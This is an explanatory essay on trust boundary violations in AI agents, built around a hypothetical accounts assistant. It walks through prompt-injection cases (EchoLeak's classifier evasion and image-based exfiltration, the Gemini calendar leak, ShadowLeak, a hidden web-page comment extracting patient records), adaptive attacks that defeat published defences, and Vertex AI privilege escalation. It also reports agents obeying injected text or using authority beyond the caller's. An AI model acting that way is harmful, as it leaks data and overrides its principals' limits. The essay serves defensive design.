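# Trust boundary violations in AI agents, and why they are hard to repair in production

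## Trust boundaries and the parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses actions, such as opening a file, querying a database, sending an email or paying a bill, and the surrounding software carries them out. Along the way, the model reads text from the people who run the agent or give it work, and also from strangers, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email. These sources do not deserve equal trust. The agent's trust boundaries are the points where their text, or a request based on it, passes from one part of the system to another.

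A trust boundary violation happens when something from the less trusted side crosses the boundary and gains influence or authority without an independent check. The problem predates language models, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Trust boundaries in ordinary software

In computer security, a trust boundary is a point where data or execution changes its level of trust, or where two parties with different privileges exchange data or commands. For example, data crosses a trust boundary when a visitor submits a form to a web server, and execution crosses one when a program started by an ordinary user gains administrator rights.

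MITRE's *CWE-501*, the entry for trust boundary violation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the boundary as a line through a program. Data on one side is untrusted, the program treats data on the other side as sound, and validation code moves data across. The entry defines a violation narrowly, as mixing trusted and untrusted data in the same data structure or message. In its example, web code copies a username from an incoming request into the session object (the server's record of a visit) before checking that the visitor has logged in. This causes no harm until another programmer reads the username from the session and assumes that it has been checked.

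An agent mixes trusted and untrusted text by design, since its model reads everything as one sequence. So it helps to focus on what the untrusted text goes on to influence, rather than on the mixing itself.

### Principals, authority and the confused deputy

A principal is a person, program or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Authority is the set of actions that a principal or program can carry out. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the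 right level of management.

Programs usually get their authority more loosely than that. On most computers, a program can open any file that the user who started it can open, just by naming the file. The system grants the request based on whose program it is. This is called ambient authority. The permission comes from the program's surroundings, and the request doesn't show which permission the program meant to use, or for whom.

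The standard example of what goes wrong is a story about a compiler. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls the story "nearly true" and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and anyone running it could name a file to receive debugging output. It also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in (SYSX)STAT, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The same directory held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing records.

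Hardy goes through the obvious repairs, and none of them works. The compiler cannot reject file names in other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It cannot reject everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the engineers added the licence.

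Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program state whose authority it was using for a given request. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were kinds of authority other than file access. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

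### What a sound check requires

Tymshare's operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. The requirements security engineers set for a check help explain what was missing.

The classic statement is fifty-four years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different clearances could share one computer. The report describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind it may do. It sets three requirements:

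- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that an intruder can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the second requirement failed. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.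 Anderson also wrote that a system not designed for security from the start has "little chance" of becoming secure by retrofit.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the second requirement complete mediation, which means that every access to every object must be checked for authority. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. If a system remembers the result of an earlier check, it has to update that result when someone's authority changes. They add that designers must find a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which applies directly to agents. Tymshare had no such method, so its operating system could detect that the request came from the compiler, but not that the file name came from a user with no right to the file.

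### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software around an agent's model. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls and applies any permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine.

The harness first assembles the context, the single sequence of text that the model will read. In Codex, the context starts as a list of items: standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the permissions in force, the current working directory, and finally the user's message. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give its content. In decreasing order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

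The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as printing a file called README.md. The request is only text, so the harness has to execute it. The harness appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which may request another call. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives its final answer. Everything said and done so far stays in the context until the context grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

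So the model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. The power to delete a file or move money lies in the harness, the tools and the credentials they hold, and a check placed there can stop an action. An instruction in the context can only make the model less likely to propose one. Codex has both kinds of control, but they differ in scope. It has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and a message in the model's context that describes it. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits, because the sandbox does not, in Anderson's terms, mediate calls to them.

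Prompt injection usually enters an agent through tool output returned to the context. In a prompt injection, an outsider places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, separates the direct form, in which the attacker controls the prompt, from the indirect form, in which the attacker controls something the agent reads later, such as a file, a web page or an email. In one of its examples, a user asks for a summary of new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice, but its formatting hides a paragraph telling the AI assistant to delete as many files as it can. The user's mail program never displays that paragraph, but the model receives it in the same context as the user's request.

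### An accounts assistant and its five boundaries

The example from here on is a firm's accounts assistant, an agent that clerks in the finance department ask for help with supplier invoices. It reads supplier emails, consults the firm's ledger, keeps notes between sessions, pays invoices and sends email. The payment tool takes a payee, an account number and an amount, and pays from the firm's bank account with the firm's own credential, regardless of what text led the model to propose the payment. The firm and its clerks are the assistant's principals. Suppliers are not, although the model reads their emails all day. This design puts the assistant in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the firm's authority to pay but takes account numbers from people who lack that authority.

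*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks and defences by five boundaries around an agent. The user-agent boundary separates a user's requests from the developers' higher-priority instructions. The agent-tool boundary lies between the agent and the external tools it calls, and covers tool descriptions as well as results. The agent-execution boundary is where a decision becomes a real action. The agent-agent boundary covers messages and shared state among several agents. The system-environment boundary is where web pages, documents, emails and stored memories enter, and the agent should treat them only as observations. All five apply to the accounts assistant, though one is not yet in use.

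| Boundary | Where it lies in the accounts assistant | An example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-agent | A clerk's request joins the firm's standing rules in the context | A clerk's wording lifts a payment limit that the firm set |
| Agent-tool | Descriptions and results from the ledger, mail and payment tools reach the model | Text in a tool's description changes which account the assistant pays |
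| Agent-execution | The harness turns a proposed payment or email into a real one | The model's output goes to the bank as a payment order with no check in between |
| Agent-agent | Empty, unless the firm adds (say) a second agent that matches invoices to orders | The assistant treats the second agent's "approved" as the firm's approval |
| System-environment | Supplier emails, attachments and saved notes enter the context | A sentence from a supplier's email becomes a standing rule in the notes |

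Some attacks fit more than one boundary. An attack in a supplier's email reaches the model through the mail tool, so it could be classed as either agent-tool or system-environment. Jing and colleagues class a poisoned web page as system-environment and malicious API output as agent-tool, which suggests classifying attacks by who wrote the harmful text. By that rule, the failure belongs to the environment if the supplier wrote the text, and to the tool if the mail service altered an honest message. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that some cases require judgement.

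When a failure involves several boundaries, Jing and colleagues assign it to the first one violated. Suppose the assistant reads an email on Monday, saves a line of it as a note, and pays the wrong account on Friday because of that note. The firm notices the payment, but the first violation was on Monday. Tracing the failure to the first boundary helps with diagnosis, but the repair doesn't have to be made there, since a check on the payment itself could still have stopped the loss.

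The agent-execution boundary also depends on what the code an agent writes can reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early version of the company's service for running agents, in which code written by the model Claude ran in the same container (an isolated package of software) as the credentials. A prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The company's engineers then moved the credentials out of the sandboxed code's reach. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the early layout as a common architectural choice, with the harness running in the same container as the files it works on and code execution next to the credentials.

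### A test for a violation

An agent needs data to cross these boundaries to be useful, so a crossing is not in itself a violation. Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and state a transfer across it may have. A transfer is a violation only if it exceeds one of these limits. For a supplier's email, a reasonable contract might let the assistant treat the contents as the supplier's claims, look up the invoice they mention, and store the message as correspondence. It would not let the email determine where money is sent.

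Where nobody has written such a contract, a reviewer can mostly judge whether a trust boundary was violated by asking what crossed it, what influence or authority that gained, and whether the less trusted side could interfere with the check on it.

Suppose an assistant receives an email that gives a new bank account for a known supplier. In one design, the model reads the email and proposes a payment to the new account, and the harness pays it without any check, so an outsider's text determines where the firm's money goes. In a second design, the model first judges whether the email looks genuine, but it reads the email to do so, and a well-written email can influence the verdict. The UT Austin slides make the same objection to defences that consist only of prompts, which rely on the component under attack to police itself. In a third design, the harness compares the account number with the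 ledger and refuses any mismatch. This works provided that the assistant cannot edit the supplier's record in the ledger. If the assistant edits that record on the basis of emails, the sender of an email can again influence the check.

The third question also helps catch a mistake that is easy to make with passwords and keys, which is to treat a message as a trusted instruction because its sender was authenticated. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, a listing in a vulnerability database, includes an April 2026 advisory about OpenClaw, an agent that runs locally under its user's control. Other software could wake the agent by sending it a message through an authenticated channel. OpenClaw put the contents of that message in the part of the prompt reserved for trusted system text. It should have treated them as an untrusted event, because authentication established only who sent the message.

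A trust boundary can fail without an attacker. Hardy does not say that the user who named the billing file meant harm, and the records would have been lost either way. The UT Austin slides list "attacker or accident" as what may control an untrusted source, and their examples include a stale file. In the accounts assistant, a supplier might forward an email thread in which one of its managers told a colleague to pay everything outstanding by Friday. If the model treats that line as an instruction to itself and the harness pays, the boundary has failed even though everyone involved was honest. The boundary can also fail without causing a loss. A supplier that really has changed banks may write to say so, and the assistant may pay the new account based on the email alone. The money reaches the supplier, but someone else may send the next such email.

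## Outside text and instructions in one context

Suppose the firm's standing rules allow the accounts assistant to pay only the accounts in the ledger, and a supplier emails asking it to use a new one. Both end up in the context, where the model has to tell the firm's rule from the outsider's request. It usually does. But nothing in how a language model runs enforces this distinction, so the outcome depends on the model's training and on how the outsider words the email.

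### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that software has converted into numbers. The model receives the whole context as a single list of tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list, and repeats the process. Every token in the list goes through the same computation, whoever wrote it.

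The roles that rank messages are also marked in this list, by special tokens that show where each message begins and ends. The model learns the ranking from training examples, much as it learns grammar. The hardware that Anderson reviewed confined a user's program regardless of what the program contained, but no part of a language model stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next token.

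A harness can strip genuine marker tokens out of an email before the model reads it, but ordinary words that resemble a marker are harder to remove. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found an example when they tested StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input. They used a program to search for text that would defeat StruQ when placed in front of the data. One text that worked began with "System:" and continued like a developer's instructions. The attack succeeded in every case they tried.

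### Why SQL injection has a cure

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a web page lets clerks search for invoices by supplier, and the program behind it pastes whatever they type into a command:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'`

In SQL injection, someone types input such as `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The input closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every invoice.

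A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE supplier = ?`, and the database parses it, which fixes what the command will do. The database then compares the value the clerk typed with the names in the supplier column and does nothing else with it. Rewording the hostile text doesn't help an attacker, because the database never parses it as part of a command.

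David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that many engineers who know SQL injection mistake prompt injection for a form of it, which is dangerous because they then expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to favour instructions over data, or mark which parts of the input are data, but in David C's view, these methods all impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

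David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's tickets could fix the compiler, but no comparable fix exists inside a model that reads a stranger's email and its principal's request together. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can get the model to do the worst its tools allow, and to constrain those tools with ordinary code, as designs such as CaMeL do. A language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

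### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chat history and placing what it finds in the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal internal data through Copilot by sending one email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the defences the attack bypassed.

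The email first had to get past a classifier, a separate model that Microsoft used to spot prompt injections. Aim's researchers worded the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. It then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make that likely, the researchers divided the email into sections, each presented as the complete guide to an everyday subject such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. Once Copilot retrieved the email, an outsider's text was in the same context as the firm's own documents, and Copilot treated it as an instruction. Of the five boundaries, the one that failed here was the system-environment boundary.

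The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is also a case of the confused deputy, because Copilot could read the files on the employee's behalf but the sender of the email had no right to them.

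The data still had to leave the company. Copilot could not send email, but it could write an answer that the employee's browser would display. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from these answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link and missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The researchers used that variant to insert an image, since browsers fetch images without waiting for a click. Microsoft had also limited the browser to images from a list of approved domains, which would not include an attacker's server. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, which then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen data. So the agent-execution boundary failed as well, because text from the model caused a network request to a destination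 that an outsider had chosen.

The link filter and the list of domains were ordinary code, and they failed because of gaps that a programmer can close after learning about them. The classifier failed because somebody reworded an email, and there are endless ways to do that.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to Ravia, customers could not have prevented an attack by changing their settings.

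In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a second case, a flaw that Miggo Security had found in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini an ordinary question about the week's meetings, Gemini read the description, summarised the victim's private meetings for a day and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could see that event. Google has since fixed the problem. Microsoft's checks on links and images would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through the calendar.

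### Training the model to tell them apart

David C's argument shows that a model can't guarantee the separation between instructions and outside text, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will confuse the two. A human clerk reads the firm's rules and suppliers' letters with the same eyes and seldom confuses them. Developers hope to train models to be at least as reliable.

The usual method is instruction-hierarchy training. Developers rank the sources of text, with web pages and tool output at the bottom, and create examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one. They then reward the model for following the higher source. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also trained Astra, its flagship model, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red produces injections and Astra learns to resist them, while OpenAI tries to preserve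 its ability to finish legitimate tasks. (A model that ignored all outside text would be safe from injection and useless for reading invoices.)

Results have improved quickly. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections in third-party content, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. Astra did less well in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, one of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group from several AI developers and from British and American government institutes, describe. Using 1,810 of its collected attacks, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

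Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests evidently differ, and Opus 5's result does not rank it above Astra.

The best single result for the optimists comes from browser agents. The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. But safeguards around the model can account for much of such a result. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on.

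Who wrote the attacks also matters. Gray Swan's came from competitions in the first months of 2026, well before OpenAI released Astra, so nobody had tailored them to it. OpenAI's internal tests used GPT-Red, the same approach that supplied the training attacks. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used tailored attacks to test 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Some defences add wording to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some put a detector around the model, and some rely on a hidden signal that the attacker is assumed not to know.

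For each defence, the researchers chose attacks likely to suit it. Their automated methods generated an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attack. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but in these tests most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of the adaptive ones.

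As a repair for EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside emails in tags and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. Spotlighting also marks off parts of the input for the model. It held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 95% of the time.

The trained defences in the study had learned from attacks that were weak or fixed in advance, so the results don't prove that Astra or Opus 5 would collapse in the same way. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition models have become more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training, at least against the kinds of attack used. Training with GPT-Red looks closer to that approach. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a system is safe against an attacker who studies it just because it has a low score on a fixed set of attacks.

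OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In one example from 2025, an email disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring contained a request for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests. Such emails are difficult to filter because the filter would have to detect a lie, often without information about the circumstances.

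OpenAI treats the agent like a customer service employee. Customers will sometimes deceive the employee, so the employer's systems cap the refunds an employee can give. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI reports that the model's training stops most of the attacks the company knows of and that Safe Url is meant to catch the rest.

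That division of labour fits OpenAI's acknowledgement in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved, which Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Similarly, according to Schneier on Security's discussion of the Opus 5 results, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

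### A low rate over many attempts

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1−p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1−p)^n

In OpenAI's internal test of Astra, 0.21% of injections got through. If each attempt had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Such a low rate is therefore little reassurance to a firm whose assistant reads a few hundred emails a day if an attacker can keep writing to it.

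Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates tend to climb more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older Anthropic model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A likely reason for the gap is that 4.7% is an average across scenarios. If attacks succeed easily in a few scenarios and hardly ever in most, the attacker soon succeeds in the weak ones and gains little from further attempts on the others.

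An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than one who repeats the same method, as the adaptive attacks showed. But David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that a firm logging failed tool calls may catch them doing so.

The value of p also depends on where the model works. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. A firm can't assume that a rate measured on coding tasks holds for an agent that reads email.

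The number of attempts an agent will face in ordinary use, n, is harder to estimate. Researchers found EchoLeak, the Gemini flaw and ShadowLeak. In ShadowLeak, a hidden passage in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look for private data in the user's inbox and send it to an outside address. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats it as a demonstration, not as evidence of a campaign against real victims. OpenAI writes that the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT mostly try to extract secrets from a conversation, but it does not say how many it sees. On the public web, an early injection could be as simple as a Wikipedia edit addressed to visiting AI agents.

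The small number of known victims is weaker evidence than it looks, because these attacks are hard to notice. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. The number of past attempts is also a poor guide to the risk for an agent that somebody decides to target, since anyone who has the accounts assistant's address can send it another email at almost no cost.

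## Agents that act with more authority than the person asking

An agent can misuse its authority even when nobody has injected text or tried to deceive it. Suppose a junior clerk asks an AI accounts assistant why staff costs rose last month. The assistant searches the ledger, finds that two managers received pay rises, and tells the clerk what they now earn. It has answered the question, but the clerk has no right to see salaries and may not have expected the answer to include any.

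The excess authority comes from the service account that firms usually use to connect an agent to their other systems. This account belongs to a program instead of a person, and it has enough rights for everything the agent's users might need. The clerks and the finance director all work through it. When a clerk asks the agent for a salary record, the ledger checks only whether the agent may read it, then returns the record. The ledger would have refused the clerk, but the agent's request doesn't identify the clerk. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even if its model resists every prompt injection.

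### Three limits on an action

An agent should take an action only if the person asking has the right to it, the agent has the right to it, and the task needs it. Written with sets, the rule is

permitted actions = C ∩ A ∩ T

where C is the caller's authority (the caller is the person asking), A is the agent's authority, and T is what the task needs. A violation is an executed action that lies in A but outside C. The agent had the power to do it, and the person it was working for did not.

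Suppose the junior clerk may pay invoices of up to £1,000, the finance director may pay up to £100,000, and the assistant's service account can pay up to £20,000.

| Request | In C? | In A? | In T? | Correct outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk asks the assistant to pay an £800 invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| The clerk asks it to pay a £15,000 invoice | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse, since paying would be a violation |
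| The director asks it to pay a £15,000 invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| The director asks it to pay a £60,000 invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse, and the director pays it directly |
| The director asks for a list of unpaid invoices, and the assistant proposes to pay one for £15,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

With a shared service account, the bank and the ledger can check only A, so they would approve every payment in the table except the one for £60,000.

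The limit on the task, T, matters most when an outsider injects text. In EchoLeak, Copilot searched files that the employee was entitled to read, so a check on the employee's rights would not have stopped it. But T is the hardest of the three to establish. An administrator can look up C and A in a list of permissions, whereas T depends on a request made in ordinary language. If the model works out T after reading a supplier's email, text in that email can widen T.

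The system must take the caller's identity from the login, not from the conversation. If the payment tool has a "requested by" field that the model fills in, a clerk can claim to be asking on the director's behalf, and the model may enter the director's name.

### A patient number that the model supplied

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant called FailMed AI to demonstrate this mistake. A patient logs in and asks about their own records. The model answers by calling a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. The tool's code uses the application's own database access to fetch the history for whatever number it receives.

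The tester logged in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant returned it. The developers then added a line to the standing instructions telling the model that it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. Next, the tester sent the assistant a web page about a diabetes study. A hidden comment in the page said that the analysis required patient 2's full history, and the assistant disclosed the record again.

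The repair that worked was a change to the tool. One version compares the requested patient number with the user number in the login session and rejects the request if they differ. A shorter version removes the patient number from the tool's inputs, and the code takes it from the session instead. The model can then call the tool for a medical history but cannot specify which patient's. When Quarkslab restored the original, weaker instructions and repeated the attack with the web page, the tool denied the request.

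Quarkslab built the application to be vulnerable, so the demonstration doesn't show how often real products have this flaw. Quarkslab also used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't show whether a current model would obey the hidden comment. But the tester's first request involved no trick and would have worked with any model that did what its user asked.

Binding a tool call to the session in this way takes little work, and it suits an application where each user owns a few records. It has two weaknesses in a larger system. First, the database still allows anything the application's account may do, so the protection depends on every tool containing the check, and a developer who adds a tool for laboratory results can forget it. Second, the tool's code must have access to each user's rights. In the accounts assistant, this would mean copying every clerk's payment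 limits from the ledger into the tools and keeping the two in sync.

### Google's Vertex AI service agents

The same gap between C and A can also open outside the conversation, in the machine that runs the agent. Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models and agents, relies on service agents. These are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can work with a customer's data. *Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber, describes two ways a user with few rights could take over one of these accounts under the default settings.

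One route goes through Agent Engine, which hosts agents that customers write. An attacker needs permission to update an existing agent. The researchers hid a program inside a currency conversion tool, and when a query made the agent call the tool, the program gave them control of the machine running the agent. They then got the service agent's token from the machine's metadata service (an internal address that supplies credentials to programs on the machine). With that token, an attacker can read all chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and possibly sensitive files in the project's storage.

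The other route goes through Ray on Vertex AI, which runs large computing jobs on a cluster of machines. This route requires only the permissions in the read-only Viewer role. Google's web console showed viewers a link to an interactive shell with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. The researchers used the shell to fetch a token that gave them read and write access to storage, logs and the BigQuery database service. A viewer could therefore change data, an action in A and outside C.

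Neither attack involved deceiving a language model. According to Shparaga and Hasson, Google replied that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to make a fix. Google's position is defensible for Agent Engine, because anyone allowed to replace a program's code can usually make that program do whatever its account allows. A customer can treat permission to update an agent as equivalent to the agent's own rights. The argument is much weaker for Ray, because an administrator who assigns a role called Viewer has no reason to expect it to allow writing to a database.

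Google's later advice came somewhat closer to the researchers' position. The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026) reports that in March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a compromised agent could misuse the excessive default permissions of its service agent. Google then updated its documentation. Abinaya reports for Cyber Security News that Google now recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, which has only the permissions the agent needs.

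A narrower account makes A smaller, so an attacker or a careless request can reach less, but C still plays no part in the decision. If the accounts assistant needs to pay £20,000 invoices for the director, even the narrowest account that lets it do so also lets it pay them for the clerk.

### Carrying the caller's identity

The ledger can apply the rule itself only if it receives the caller's identity with the request. The simplest method is for the assistant to send the caller's own session token, the string a system issues at login and later accepts as proof of that login. The ledger then blocks the clerk from seeing salaries because it treats the request as the clerk's own.

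Under this arrangement, the assistant can do everything the caller can, so when the director uses it, the £20,000 limit no longer applies and the assistant can pay £60,000 invoices. The ledger also records the assistant's payments as the director's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and notes that agents that operate websites through a browser often work this way, which leaves outside services unable to tell who acted.

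When a service can't tell that it is dealing with an agent, harm can occur without an attack. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had been able to identify the agent as text-only, it could have requested a human review.

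OAuth is the usual standard for letting one service act for a user at another without giving it the user's login. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller approves the request, an authorisation server issues an access token to the calendar, and the calendar presents the token to the airline. A token can also name its audience, the service that should accept it.

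Agents often add a step between the two services, and this is where token passthrough occurs. Suppose the assistant holds an access token for the ledger and sends it to a separate tool server, which forwards it to the ledger unchanged. The clerk's identity survives the journey. But Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several things that go wrong:

- If the tool server doesn't check the audience, it accepts tokens that an authorisation server issued for other services, and a thief with a stolen token can use the server as a route to the data.
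- The ledger may assume that the tool server has already checked the token, when neither has.
- The ledger's logs can attribute requests to the wrong source, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use it at the others.

Removing token passthrough from an existing server requires rebuilding part of it. Glama's *ADR-005* is a decision record for a server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud. It specifies a single component to replace two that failed to check tokens properly, and adds a separate step for obtaining new tokens. The server's developers accepted that the change would break existing installations.

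The alternative to forwarding a token is to trade it for a new one. In OAuth token exchange, the assistant presents the clerk's token to the authorisation server and receives a token for the ledger that names them both. The important fields might look like this:

`{"sub": "junior-clerk", "act": {"sub": "accounts-assistant"}, "aud": "ledger", "scope": "invoices:read"}`

The "sub" field identifies the person who delegated the authority, and "act" identifies the agent using it. The ledger can look up both, allow only what both may do, and record both in its log. Other services that check the "aud" field will reject the token. Of the methods described here, this is the only one that gives the ledger what it needs to compute C ∩ A, though the ledger's developers still have to write the code for this.

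South and colleagues propose a more explicit version. The user logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent, which has its own identity token. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both identities and can include an expiry time, limits on what the agent may do and a way to revoke the token. A service checks all of this before granting access.

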